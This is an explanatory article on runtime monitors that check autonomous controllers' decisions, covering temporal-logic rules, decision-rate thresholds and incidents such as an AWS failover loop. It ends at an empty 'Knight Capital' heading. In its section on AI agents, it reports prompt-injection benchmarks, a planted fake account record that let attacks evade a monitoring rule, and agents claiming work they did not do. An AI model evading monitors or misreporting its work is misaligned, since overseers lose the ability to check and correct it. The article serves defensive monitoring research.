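# Runtime monitors that watch an autonomous controller's own decisions

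## What does it mean to monitor a controller's decisions?

An autonomous controller is software that makes decisions and carries them out without waiting for a person. Examples include the failover system that moves a website's traffic away from a broken machine, a trading program, the planner in a driverless car, and an AI agent that edits files and runs commands. A runtime monitor reads events from such a system as it runs and checks whether a stated rule holds. Many monitors check the equipment the controller steers or the data it receives. Others check the controller's own decisions: how often it makes them, whether it keeps reversing them, whether it had permission, and whether it left a usable record.

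### The control loop

*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026), a review of automation in telecommunication networks, describes the loop in which controllers usually work. The software observes the state of the network, analyses it, decides on a correction, applies it, and then observes the network again to see what happened. Engineers call this pattern MAPE-K, for Monitor, Analyse, Plan and Execute over shared Knowledge. The "Monitor" step is the controller's own observation of the system it controls, and is easily confused with a runtime monitor, which observes the controller.

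A controller's decisions affect what it observes next, so one decision can help cause another. When a failover system removes a server, the remaining servers take over its traffic. The extra load makes them more likely to look unhealthy the next time the system checks them, which may lead it to remove another.

A decision, in this setting, is a single choice by the controller to act, change state or refuse an action. For example, a failover system makes a decision when it refuses to switch even though a rule would have allowed it. If the controller runs through its loop and finds nothing to do, it hasn't made a decision.

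The military strategist John Boyd described a similar loop with the steps observe, orient, decide and act. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that people who apply it to automation tend to neglect "orient", where Boyd placed nearly all the complexity. Software logs can easily omit this step too. The log line "removed server B" records the decision and the action, but how the controller interpreted its readings stays hidden unless it also records a rationale, meaning its reason for the decision.

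### Watching decisions, equipment or inputs

Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, sort the checks a monitor can run on an autonomous aircraft into five levels. At the lowest level, the monitor checks whether a single sensor reports on time and within its expected range. At the second, it compares several sensors that ought to agree. At the third, it checks the aircraft as a whole, for example that a commanded climb produces a gain in altitude within three seconds. At the fourth, it checks whether the mission is still feasible, and at the highest, whether the aircraft respects its operating limits, such as a virtual fence around a field.

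Nearly all of these checks concern the aircraft and its sensors. Even the rule about climbing, which mentions a command, tests the aircraft's response. Suppose a planner switches between climb and descent commands every five seconds while the aircraft is well inside the fence. The sensors work and the aircraft responds promptly, so every check just listed passes until the battery runs low. Only a monitor that reads the sequence of commands could detect the problem before then.

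A similar gap appears when engineers choose their monitors by analysing a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, go through such an argument claim by claim and ask what evidence during operation would defeat each claim. For each item of evidence, they record what to monitor, the criterion for judging it, and the trigger that signals trouble. The procedure is sensible and helps engineers justify their choice of monitors. But the examples for a driverless car are things like missed detections across the fleet, changes to the vehicle, and driving conditions that differ from those expected in development. The method would work just as well on a claim such as "the planner does not reverse itself without cause", but only if someone had first put that claim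 into the safety case.

A pattern of decisions can also be a problem even when each decision looks fine. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI systems that act in the physical world, lists repeated replanning and frequent activation of safety filters among the signs that safety margins are shrinking, even when no individual event is a failure. Belter and Głąbowski describe a similar problem with several controllers, where one uses more resources to raise a network's throughput while another cuts the available resources to save energy. Each acts reasonably by its own objective, but the service gets worse. To detect either problem, a monitor needs a trace, which is the time-ordered sequence of events. In the second case, the trace has to cover more than one controller.

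Monitoring decisions has an equally large blind spot. A controller with a broken sensor could make few decisions, and make them consistently, stay within its permissions, record everything, and still be wrong every time, so checks on inputs and equipment remain necessary.

### The four signals

Four signals cover most of what a monitor can look for in a controller's decisions:

- The decision rate is the number of decisions per unit of time within a stated window, and an unusually high one may mean that the controller is overreacting.
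- Oscillation is repeated switching between the same states that no change in the situation justifies.
- A breach of granted authority is a decision that falls outside the actions, arguments and conditions that someone entitled to do so has permitted.
- A gap in the audit trail, the stored records from which people can later reconstruct and check decisions, is a decision that left no entry or left one without a rationale.

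These checks need different data. A monitor can compute a decision rate from timestamps alone. To judge whether switching is needless, it also needs some knowledge of the situation, since the controller may be responding to conditions that are themselves changing back and forth. To check whether a decision was within the controller's authority, it needs a written grant of that authority, which people often leave vague. A monitor can't detect a missing entry by reading the audit trail alone, so it needs a second source that shows what the controller did.

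The monitor reports whether each rule is satisfied, violated or not yet decided. Rules often remain undecided. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues, 2019), a report on runtime verification, the field that checks running systems against stated rules, notes that a monitor may run forever without reaching a verdict. For example, it can't tell that the rule "Every removed server eventually returns" has been violated, because a missing server might still come back. Adding a deadline to the rule solves this problem, but writing rules precisely enough for a machine to check takes its own skill.

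### Where a monitor can sit

Ahrendt and colleagues list four ways to get data out of a running program: reading the logs it already writes, inserting extra code into it, wrapping the library functions it calls, and using the interfaces of its execution environment, such as those of the operating system. For decisions, it helps to group the possible arrangements more coarsely, by what produces the data, which gives three places for a monitor.

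A monitor can be part of the controller's own program. A few lines of code that count the servers already out of service before each new removal would be enough. Such a monitor can read variables that are never logged, and it can stop an action before it happens. But the inserted code may interfere with the original program, as Ahrendt and colleagues warn, and a crash or a bad update can disable both the controller and its monitor.

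A monitor can also run as a separate program that works from shared data, typically the controller's own log. This takes little extra work because the log usually exists already, and the monitor keeps running if the controller stops. But log formats are often loosely defined, and the log may lack an entry the monitor needs. The monitor will also miss any decision that the controller fails to log.

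The third place is outside the controller, where the monitor collects its own data at a point that the controller's actions have to pass through. *AgentSight* (2025) does this for AI agents. It uses eBPF, which runs small, pre-checked programs inside an operating system's kernel, to observe the agent at two boundaries. At the network boundary it intercepts encrypted traffic, which contains evidence of what the agent was trying to do, and at the kernel boundary it records the system calls through which the agent acts. These data form an independent record if the controller can neither write nor alter them.

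An outside monitor, however, can observe only what crosses the controller's boundary, so it misses any rationale that stays inside and may not detect a refusal. Such monitors are also harder to write and to move between platforms than a script that reads a log. A team that cares about both missing decisions and missing reasons probably needs to monitor in two of the three places.

Monitors placed at the same point can respond differently to a violation. Manheim and Homewood separate control, which acts before or during operation to prevent failures, from oversight, which mostly detects and remedies them. They class anomaly detection as oversight because an alert prevents nothing until someone or something intervenes. A monitor that only sends alerts is therefore oversight. If it can block an action or switch to a fallback (a simpler, trusted behaviour that replaces the controller's), it is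 part of the control system.

### What developers monitor in practice

There is little evidence on practice. In the closest survey, *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues asked engineers and researchers how they monitored or assured the behaviour of autonomous components at runtime. Only 34 people answered this question. The most common method was monitoring the values and ranges of variables (29%), while 21% monitored requirements and 16% cross-checked that commanded actions had their intended effect. Cross-checking is the closest of these to monitoring decisions, but it examines their consequences. Monitoring requirements could also cover decisions if a project's requirements include rules about them.

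These figures are weak evidence. The results came out in 2025, but the answers date from April to June 2019. Respondents could choose several methods, yet the shares for a companion question, on how projects handle violations, add up to nearly 100%, so 29% may well be a share of all answers rather than of respondents. If it is a share of respondents, it represents ten people, and even a random sample of 34 would have a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way. The sample wasn't random, because the team recruited through its own contacts, mailing lists and conferences. Of the respondents who named an industry, 40% worked in space. Only 12% of the autonomous components in the survey used machine learning, so the survey is a poor guide to AI agents.

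*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners, 77% of whom monitored their systems in production. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which the paper cites, found that most models in production had no monitoring at all, so the true share is uncertain. Practitioners in the 2025 survey mainly monitored the quality of the model's output, response time, use of computing resources, and drift in the input data. Naveed and colleagues sorted the answers into eight categories, none of which covers how often a system decides or whether it reverses its decisions. For 40% of participants, finding and fixing a problem took between three days and more than a week, and a fast controller can make a great many decisions in that time.

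People do much of the monitoring of AI agents themselves. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners who use agents for programming. Of these, 73.9% reviewed the agent's changes by hand, 67.0% read its reasoning trace or logs, and 39.1% used another tool or agent to check the work. While 62.6% doubted what agents claimed to be doing, the logs and reasoning traces that most respondents read are largely the agent's own account. Looking at the changed files is a better test, and one interviewee described stepping in whenever an agent claimed to have done something but showed no changes. Another said that the activity of sub-agents, the helpers an agent starts to work in parallel, was practically impossible to perceive. All of these findings are self-reported. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes research on how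 people oversee AI systems in real settings as only beginning.

### A server example

In October 2025, a controller at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, repeatedly removed healthy machines from service and then returned them. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the episode as one part of a larger outage. The controller belonged to a load balancer, a service that spreads incoming requests over many machines. Its health-check subsystem had started to bring new machines into service before their network settings had fully arrived, so checks on healthy machines alternated between failing and passing. Each failure took capacity out of service, and the next success brought it back.

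The alternating results put extra load on the health-check subsystem and slowed it down. The delays triggered automatic failovers, which removed even more capacity. Customers' connection errors began at 5:30 a.m., and AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. At 9:36 engineers switched off automatic failover, which let the healthy machines return to service. AWS later announced a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer may remove during a failover. This limit constrains the controller's decisions without changing the health checks.

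An invented example with some of the same features is small enough to check by hand. A controller manages the servers behind a website, removing any that seem to be failing and returning them when they seem to have recovered. It is authorized to keep up to three servers out of service at once without a person's approval. Over ten minutes, it logs ten decisions. The network's separate record shows the same ten changes and one more.

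| Time (min:sec) | Decision (invented data) | Reason in the controller's log | Where the decision appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Remove A | Given | Log and network record |
| 1:00 | Return A | Given | Log and network record |
| 2:00 | Remove A | Given | Log and network record |
| 3:00 | Return A | Given | Log and network record |
| 4:00 | Remove A | Given | Log and network record |
| 4:30 | Remove B | Given | Log and network record |
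| 5:00 | Return A | Given | Log and network record |
| 5:10 | Remove C | Given | Log and network record |
| 5:20 | Remove D | None | Log and network record |
| 5:30 | Remove E | Given | Log and network record |
| 6:00 | Remove F | No entry | Network record only |

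## How is a rule about decisions turned into a running check?

To build a monitor, an engineer chooses which events it will read, writes the rule in a formal language, and uses a tool to translate the rule into a small program. The program reads the trace one event at a time and gives a verdict after each.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, contrast runtime verification with model checking, which examines every possible execution of a system and therefore needs a complete description of it. A monitor judges only one execution, which is usually much easier and doesn't require access to the controller's internals.

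### Writing and compiling the rule

The server controller in the invented example may keep up to three servers out of service without a person's approval. A monitor can check this rule with two yes-or-no facts about each event, *over* (this removal takes the number of servers out of service above three) and *approve* (a person gives approval).

Ordinary code works out these facts before any logic is applied. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a system called ContrAgent that works this way. It monitors an AI agent's tool calls, which are requests to run functions such as issuing a refund. Counters keep the running totals, so the logic receives only the result of a comparison, such as whether a total is more than three.

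The rule itself is usually written in temporal logic, which adds operators about order in time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The best-known version is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), temporal logic is now the dominant language for specifying rules in the verification of language-model agents. These are the main operators:

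| Symbol | In words | True at a given event if |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next | p holds at the next event |
| F p | eventually | p holds now or at some later event |
| G p | always | p holds now and at every later event |
| p U q | p until q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every event before that |
| O p | once | p holds now or held at some earlier event |
| H p | historically | p holds now and held at every earlier event |
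| p S q | p since q | q holds now or held earlier, and p has held at every event after that |

With "¬" for "not", the server rule becomes ¬over U approve: no removal above the limit until someone approves.

The state machine for this rule has three states. It starts in "waiting" and stays there until either *over* occurs, which moves it to "violated", or *approve* occurs, which moves it to "satisfied". It never leaves either of those two states. The first nine decisions in the controller's log leave it in "waiting". The tenth removes server E at 5:30, which takes a fourth server out of service, so *over* occurs and the verdict becomes "violated". The rule is crude because one approval would permit every later excess, but a better rule can be turned into a check by the same steps.

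Bauer and colleagues' method produces the smallest deterministic machine for a given rule. They tried it on a standard collection of specification patterns, and almost all the machines for the LTL rules had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

Long rules can be much harder to compile into state machines. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative called progression, which rewrites the rule after each event into whatever remains to be checked, without building a state machine. After an unexplained removal, for example, "every removal is eventually explained" becomes "an explanation is due, and every later removal must be explained too". Progression handled 18% more of the test cases than state machines, which ran out of time on large rules. On cases that both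 handled, state machines were about twice as fast.

### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

A monitor has to judge a trace that is still growing, so Bauer and colleagues define its verdict by the trace's possible continuations. The rule is violated if no continuation could satisfy it, and satisfied if every continuation would. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive. With only two verdicts, a monitor could not distinguish a rule that can no longer be broken from one that hasn't been broken yet. Under this definition, a correct monitor also reports a violation at the earliest event that makes it unavoidable.

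As with the earlier rule that every removed server eventually returns, a deadline can decide whether a rule ever gets a definite verdict. Compare these two, where "→" means "if … then" and the numbers in brackets are seconds:

- Every removal is eventually explained: G(remove → F explain)
- Every removal is explained within five seconds: G(remove → F[0,5] explain)

At 5:20 the controller removes server D without giving a reason. The "eventually" rule stays undecided however long the monitor waits. The monitor can't declare the rule satisfied early either, because the next removal might go unexplained. Under the five-second rule, nothing that happens after 5:25 can make up for the missing reason, so the verdict is "violated".

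Mascle, Neider and colleagues (2021) explain the general property, called monitorability, in *From LTL to rLTL monitoring*. A rule is monitorable if every finite trace can be continued in a way that leads to a definite verdict. The five-second rule is monitorable, but the "eventually" rule is not, and neither were 44% of the formulas in Bauer and colleagues' experiments.

For traces that end, however, such as an AI agent's session, Winkler and colleagues use a version of LTL in which every rule is monitorable. It splits "not yet decided" into "currently satisfied" and "currently violated", and whichever applies when the trace ends becomes final. In ContrAgent, a rule that every refund must be followed by a confirmation stays undecided during the session and fails if the session ends with a refund unconfirmed. A rule that uses "eventually" can therefore be useful for an agent that works for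 an hour, but it's close to useless for a failover system that runs for years.

Even the five-second rule needs some care:

- A monitor that wakes only when an event arrives won't notice at 5:25 that the deadline has passed. It will find out at 5:30, when the controller removes E. Reporting on time requires a timer.
- In plain LTL, *remove* and *explain* don't refer to particular servers. With a fifteen-second deadline, the reason given for E at 5:30 would count as the missing reason for D. The rule should say "for every server s, if the controller removes s, it explains the removal of s". This takes first-order temporal logic, which has variables. Metric first-order temporal logic also has time limits, and a tool called MonPoly can monitor a large part of it.
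- "Violated" is permanent, so the monitor has nothing to add about later removals. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, avoids this by dropping the outer "always" and checking the condition inside it afresh at each step.

A rule about the past is easier to handle because the monitor doesn't have to wait for a deadline. For example, it can check the rule "Before each removal, the controller has recorded a reason" at the moment of removal.

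### Counting decisions and measuring margins

Plain temporal logic can express that one removal followed another, but it can't directly express how many took place in the last minute, so a rule about the decision rate needs a language that supports counting. An engineer could list every arrangement of a few events over a few steps, but the formula would grow quickly, and it would measure time in steps rather than seconds.

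One solution is to add counting to temporal logic. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) used MonPoly to flag three or more operations of the same device within six hours. On an invented log with operations at hours 0, 2, 5, 30, 33 and 40, it raised an alert only at hour 5.

Another is a stream language, in which each quantity is a sequence of values and equations define new sequences from old ones. Lola could express the number of servers out of service as `out := out[-1,0] + change`. Here `change` is 1 for a removal and −1 for a return, and `out[-1,0]` is the previous value of `out`, or 0 at the start. Another equation could count the decisions in the last minute, though it would not determine what count should raise an alarm. On the controller's log, this count is two at 4:30 and five at 5:30, if it includes decisions exactly a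 minute old.

Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues spent about a year applying Lola to unmanned aircraft at the German Aerospace Center (*Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS*). They had to add floating-point arithmetic and trigonometric functions, but the language suited the work because the monitor shares a flight computer with the controller and needs only a fixed amount of memory, as long as the specification doesn't look arbitrarily far into the future. Schumann, Rozier and others at NASA had already monitored unmanned aircraft in work that led to the R2U2 monitor. Adolf and colleagues say their approach differs in that Lola supports statistics directly and their software instrumentation can read the internal state of components.

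RTLola, Lola's real-time successor, is good at numerical work but, according to Kekatos and colleagues, weaker at matching arbitrary names across events. It would therefore suit a rule about the decision rate better than one that pairs each removal with its explanation.

A monitor can also use numbers to report how close a rule is to being broken. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) presents a tool that computes these robustness scores. The score for "x is greater than c" is x − c, "not" reverses the sign, "or" takes the larger of two scores, and "always" takes the lowest score over the period. A positive score means the rule holds, and a negative score means it's broken. In one of the paper's examples, a signal must never exceed 1.1. A run that peaks just below the limit scores +0.048, and one that overshoots scores −0.198.

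For the server limit, the score is three minus the number of servers out of service. It falls to 0 at 5:20, when the controller is still within its limit but has no margin left, and to −1 ten seconds later, when the controller exceeds the limit. The score would give an operator ten seconds' warning, which a yes-or-no verdict can't.

A good score can be misleading, because a run can satisfy a rule without testing it. Yamaguchi and colleagues consider a rule that every request must be granted within five time units. A run with no requests scores +1. Similarly, a controller that never removes a server satisfies every rule about explaining removals. RTAMT has a variant that detects such cases.

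Scores of this kind also need a quantity to measure, which a check like "was a reason recorded?" doesn't have. Mascle and colleagues instead grade violations by how persistent they are, so a fact that fails briefly and then holds counts as a milder violation than one that never holds. With these graded verdicts, every formula from Bauer and colleagues' experiments becomes monitorable.

### Missing and reordered events

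All of this assumes the trace is right. In the server example, the removal of F never reached the log, so a monitor that reads only the log can't check it. If an explanation had been missing from the log instead, the monitor would have reported a violation that never happened.

Ferrando states that no monitor can judge two traces correctly if they look the same to it but require different verdicts. One experiment shows this with an agent that may send a report about an incident only if that incident has been approved. The experiment used eight scripted requests to send a report, six unsafe and two safe. With all the relevant events, the monitors handled all eight correctly. When Ferrando removed the incident identifiers, approval for one incident let through a report about another. When the monitor received the reporting events but not the approvals, it blocked both safe reports.

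The five-second rule requires an explanation after the removal, so it would also flag a well-documented decision if the explanation reached the monitor first. This could happen because the controller recorded its reason before removing the server, or because the two messages arrived in the wrong order. Sorting by timestamp may help if the clocks agree, but the monitor then has to wait for late messages, which delays its verdicts.

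Filtering can cause a subtler error. If a rule requires approval within the last six steps, discarding events that seem irrelevant makes an old approval look more recent.

### Tests on AI agents

Kekatos and colleagues tested rules of this kind on recorded runs of AI agents. Most of the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. They also used STAC, a set of 483 attacks, each a series of tool calls that look harmless individually and end in a harmful one. No agent ran during the tests. The researchers converted each recording into a trace and checked it against five rules, each requiring approval before a risky action. The risky actions were deleting things, disabling protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing devices or settings.

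On AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%). In about three quarters of these, a rule fired before the final harmful call. But the rules also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). On STAC, they flagged 347 of the 483 attacks (71.8%). STAC contains only attacks, so it can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate.

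Temporal logic contributed almost nothing to these results. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval, because the user speaks only once, to give the initial instruction. "Approved earlier" was therefore always false, and the rules flagged every risky action. As Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge, a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts. On banking tasks, where moving money is often the job, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. The benchmarks also didn't record timestamps, so the researchers could test rules with deadlines only on logs they had written themselves.

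The history in a trace was useful where it existed. One refined rule flagged a bank transfer only if the recipient had never appeared in earlier account data. Compared with flagging every transfer, this reduced the share of harmless banking runs that raised an alarm from 44% to 24%, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. There were only 25 harmless banking runs, but the reduction in alarms also appeared when the researchers pooled runs from many models.

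The refined rule was also easy to fool. A single planted line, formatted like an account record, made 94% of the flagged banking runs pass. The researchers fixed this by having the rule accept a record only if it was returned in response to a lookup the agent had made. The fix stopped every planted line they tried and left detection and false alarms unchanged.

Xiao and colleagues report far fewer false alarms on AgentDojo, with only 0.8% of harmless tasks affected. Their rules reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models. However, they took the list of legitimate recipients partly from the benchmark's reference solutions. In a real deployment, someone would have to supply that information for each task.

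They also tested ContrAgent while an agent was running, on customer-service tasks with written procedures. It blocked 98% of the tasks that the procedures forbade, compared with 32% for the unsupervised agent, and the agent completed 90% of permitted tasks, down from 91% without supervision. When a second language model acted as judge, it blocked as many forbidden tasks, but the agent completed only 24% of permitted ones. ContrAgent's results are impressive, but its rules came from the same procedures that the benchmark uses for scoring, so the test mostly shows how well it enforces a rule that is already right. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's software.

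Other experiments combine different kinds of rules. Ferrando paired a temporal monitor, which checked for recent approvals and backups, with ordinary code that inspected the content and destination of reports. In 34 scripted decisions, six of them unsafe, each monitor alone let two unsafe actions through. Together they stopped all six and blocked no safe actions. Ferrando chose the cases to need both monitors, so the experiment shows that they can work together but not how often an agent would need both.

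Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, combined rules about place, time and the meaning of text in simulated missions such as medical evacuation. Using all three kinds of rule stopped every attack, while using only one or two let a substantial share succeed. They also warn that one tool call can make several facts true at once. If the trace gives these facts to the monitor one by one, the monitor may treat them as successive events, which distorts its time windows without causing any visible error.

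### A correct monitor and the right rule

A monitor can fail because its code doesn't match the rule or because the rule doesn't match what people wanted. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) calls a monitor "verified" if its code matches the rule, and "validated" if the rule matches the intention. The paper is about Copilot, a stream language that NASA uses to write monitors for experimental vehicles. Copilot translates each monitor into C, and a mistake in translation could make a sound rule useless.

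CopilotVerifier checks each translated monitor separately, which is much less work than proving the whole translator correct. It proves that the original monitor and the C program are bisimilar, meaning that if they are in matching states and receive the same input, they raise the same alarms and move to matching states again. Since they also start in matching states, they agree on every possible trace. While developing the tool, the team found several bugs in Copilot, including memory errors and a bug that made the C code give the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0.

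Such a proof can't establish that the rule is good. In the AgentDojo and STAC study, Kekatos and colleagues ran four monitors on the STAC attacks, including one with a machine-checked algorithm and another that a separate team developed. All four flagged the same 347 attacks. This is strong evidence that the monitors computed the rules correctly, but the same rules also flagged most of the harmless banking runs.

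Mistakes can also arise when software decides what counts as an event. The study recognised approvals by keywords in tool names, and one keyword, "ack", accidentally matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Correcting this and a similar error, neither of which a proof about the monitor's code would have revealed, raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

Adolf and colleagues found writing specifications extremely difficult and expensive, but thought it had immense benefits for testing and debugging. Language models can now draft formal rules from ordinary sentences, but in *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025), Ferrando warns that the drafts can contain subtle flaws and need checking. ContrAgent translates each drafted rule back into plain language for a person to review. This should catch many mistakes, but probably not all, because two different rules can have the same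 natural translation. For example, "Every removal is explained within fifteen seconds" describes both the rule that matches each explanation to its server and the rule that accepts E's reason for D. Replaying the ten-minute log would show the difference, because only the first rule flags the removal of D.

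## When does a high decision rate show overreaction?

The decision rate is the easiest of the four signals to compute, but it is easy to misread. If five servers break within a minute, a good failover system removes five servers within a minute. A controller that has started removing healthy machines could produce the same count.

It helps to keep three measures apart:

- Decisions per window is the plain count, such as ten decisions in ten minutes.
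- Decisions per change in the situation compares that count with the number of events that called for a decision, such as servers that really failed or recovered.
- Size is how much each decision affects, such as the share of a website's capacity or the value of a trade.

In a real emergency the count rises, but the controller still makes about one decision per change. When a controller overreacts, both measures rise.

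The size of a decision needs its own limit because one large decision can do more damage than thousands of small ones. AWS's planned limit on how much capacity a load balancer may remove is an example. Counting decisions can miss a large one completely. In May 2022, according to the FCA (2024), a British financial regulator, a trader at the bank Citigroup who meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million mistakenly created one worth $444 billion. A monitor that counted baskets would have counted only one. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of the order, and the other $189 billion went to an algorithm, which had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled the order. A person made this mistake, but a controller could produce such an order just as easily.

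A low rate can also be a warning, since a controller that has crashed or got stuck makes no decisions. A single empty ten-minute window is weak evidence of this if the controller averages three independent decisions per ten minutes, because about one window in 20 will be empty by chance. But the probability that a given half-hour will be empty by chance is only about 0.0001. A heartbeat is a more direct check. The controller logs every pass through its loop, even when it finds nothing to do, and the monitor raises an alarm when the entries stop.

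### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the server controller from the invented example normally makes three decisions per ten minutes. If the decisions are independent and the average is steady, the count in each ten-minute window follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly *k* decisions is e⁻³ × 3ᵏ / k!. The probability of ten or more is about 0.0011. A monitor with a threshold of ten would therefore raise a false alarm in about one window in 907, which at 144 windows a day is about once every six days.

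The controller's ten-minute log contains exactly ten decisions, so this monitor would fire at 5:30, when the controller removes server E.

The estimate of six days assumes separate windows, each starting where the last one ended. Such windows can split a burst in two, so that neither half reaches the threshold. A monitor can avoid this by recounting the previous ten minutes after every decision, but this creates many more chances for a false alarm. Decisions arrive at 0.3 per minute, and the probability that exactly nine others arrived in the ten minutes before any given decision is 0.0027. The count therefore reaches ten by chance about 0.3 × 0.0027 = 0.00081 times per minute, or once every 21 hours.

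A shorter window works better on this log. If the monitor counts decisions over the last minute, with a threshold of five, it still fires at 5:30, but the count reaches the threshold by chance only about once in nine days. However, a one-minute window is poor at detecting a slight rise in the rate.

### When failures come together

The weakest assumption here is that decisions are independent. A return normally follows each removal, so decisions come at least in pairs. One broken network switch can also cut off a whole rack of servers.

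Suppose instead that independent incidents occur once every ten minutes on average, and that each leads to three decisions at once. The average is still three decisions per window, but four incidents are now enough to pass the threshold of ten. The probability of four or more incidents in a window is about 0.019, so the monitor raises a false alarm about every nine hours.

| Alarm threshold (decisions in ten minutes) | Average time between false alarms, independent decisions | Average time between false alarms, decisions in threes |
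|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 hours | 2 hours |
| 10 | 6 days | 9 hours |
| 12 | 97 days | 9 hours |
| 16 | About 150 years | 12 days |

If decisions are independent, raising the threshold from ten to twelve makes false alarms about 15 times rarer. But if each incident produces three decisions, raising it has no effect, because the fourth incident takes the count from nine to twelve, which meets both thresholds.

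A team can check whether a Poisson distribution fits by comparing the variance of past decision counts with their mean. The two are equal in a Poisson distribution, but if decisions come in groups of three, the variance is three times the mean. If the variance is clearly larger, it's safer to take the threshold from the historical record, such as the count that only one past window in a thousand exceeded. But a month contains only 4,320 ten-minute windows, so about four of them would determine the threshold. And if the controller was already overreacting during that month, its overreactions would count as normal.

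A monitor can also treat decisions that arrive within a few seconds of each other as one incident. This removes many false alarms, but it could hide a runaway controller, whose decisions are likely to arrive just as close together.

### Detecting slow rises

If the average rate rises gradually from three decisions per window to five, the probability that a window reaches the threshold of ten is still only 0.032. The alarm therefore takes more than five hours on average to go off.

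The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses over many windows. After each window, the monitor updates a running sum *S* from the latest count *x*:

S ← max(0, S + x − k)

The allowance *k* lies between the normal rate and the rate that the team wants to detect. Quiet windows therefore bring the sum back towards zero, where the "max" stops it, and busy windows push it up. The monitor raises an alarm when *S* reaches a limit *h*. For Poisson counts, the standard choice of *k* is the difference between the two rates divided by the logarithm of their ratio. Here that is 2 / ln(5/3), or about 3.9, which rounds to 4. With *h* set to 10, a slow rise could look like this:

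| Window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Running sum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 |

The alarm comes in the eighth window, although no window has more than seven decisions. If the rate stays at five, this CUSUM takes about 100 minutes on average to raise an alarm. It raises a false alarm about once every eight or nine days, so it is faster than the threshold of ten without raising false alarms more often.

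The CUSUM does worse on sudden bursts. Ten decisions in one window raise its sum from 0 to only 6, so it wouldn't fire on the ten-minute log. Both methods take almost no compute, so a team worried about both kinds of problem can use both.

CUSUM has the same trouble with correlated failures as a simple threshold. It also doesn't distinguish between causes of a rise in the decision rate. If the company doubles the number of servers, failures and decisions will roughly double too, and the sum will climb until someone resets the baseline. Counting decisions per server corrects for this, but CUSUM can still flag other increases that the controller didn't cause.

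### Comparing changes made with changes needed

To distinguish overreaction from a busy day, the monitor must compare the number of decisions made with the number the situation required. *Ready for Rain?* (Herbst, Krebs and colleagues, 2016) proposes a metric that makes this comparison for cloud elasticity, which is how closely a cloud platform's resources follow demand. The controller here is an autoscaler, software that adds machines when demand rises and removes them when it falls.

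Their metric, called jitter, is the number of changes the autoscaler made minus the number of changes in demand, divided by the length of the measurement:

jitter = (changes made − changes needed) / time

Jitter is the number of changes an autoscaler makes minus the number demand requires, divided by the elapsed time. Adding two machines at once counts as two changes. Suppose demand rises from four machines to six and then falls to five over 20 minutes, which requires three changes. An autoscaler that adds two machines, removes two, adds two again and removes one has made seven changes, so its jitter is (7 − 3) / 20 = 0.2 per minute. An autoscaler that adds one machine and then does nothing has a jitter of (1 − 3) / 20 = −0.1 per minute. Positive jitter suggests that the controller is oscillating, and negative jitter suggests that it responds too slowly.

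Herbst and colleagues introduced jitter because their other metrics could miss needless changes. In their example, two platforms have too few or too many machines for the same share of the time and by the same average amount, but one makes far more changes.

Zero jitter doesn't prove that a controller is behaving well. An autoscaler that made all three changes ten minutes late would still score zero. Needless changes in the morning can also cancel out missed ones in the afternoon, so jitter is more informative over short periods. In a sample run of about six hours on a public cloud, jitter was −0.033 per minute, about two fewer changes an hour than demand called for. Despite this near-zero value, the platform had more machines than it needed 51.9% of the time and too few 8.1% of the time.

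The number of changes needed is hard to determine. Herbst and colleagues get it from a test in which they raise the load step by step, record the fewest machines that meet the performance target at each step, and then repeat the process as they lower the load. That works for a benchmark, where the tester controls the load. A monitor in production has to estimate the number, preferably from data that the controller doesn't use. If the monitor relies on the controller's health checks, a faulty check that alternates between passing and failing will make every removal and return look necessary.

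### Knight Capital

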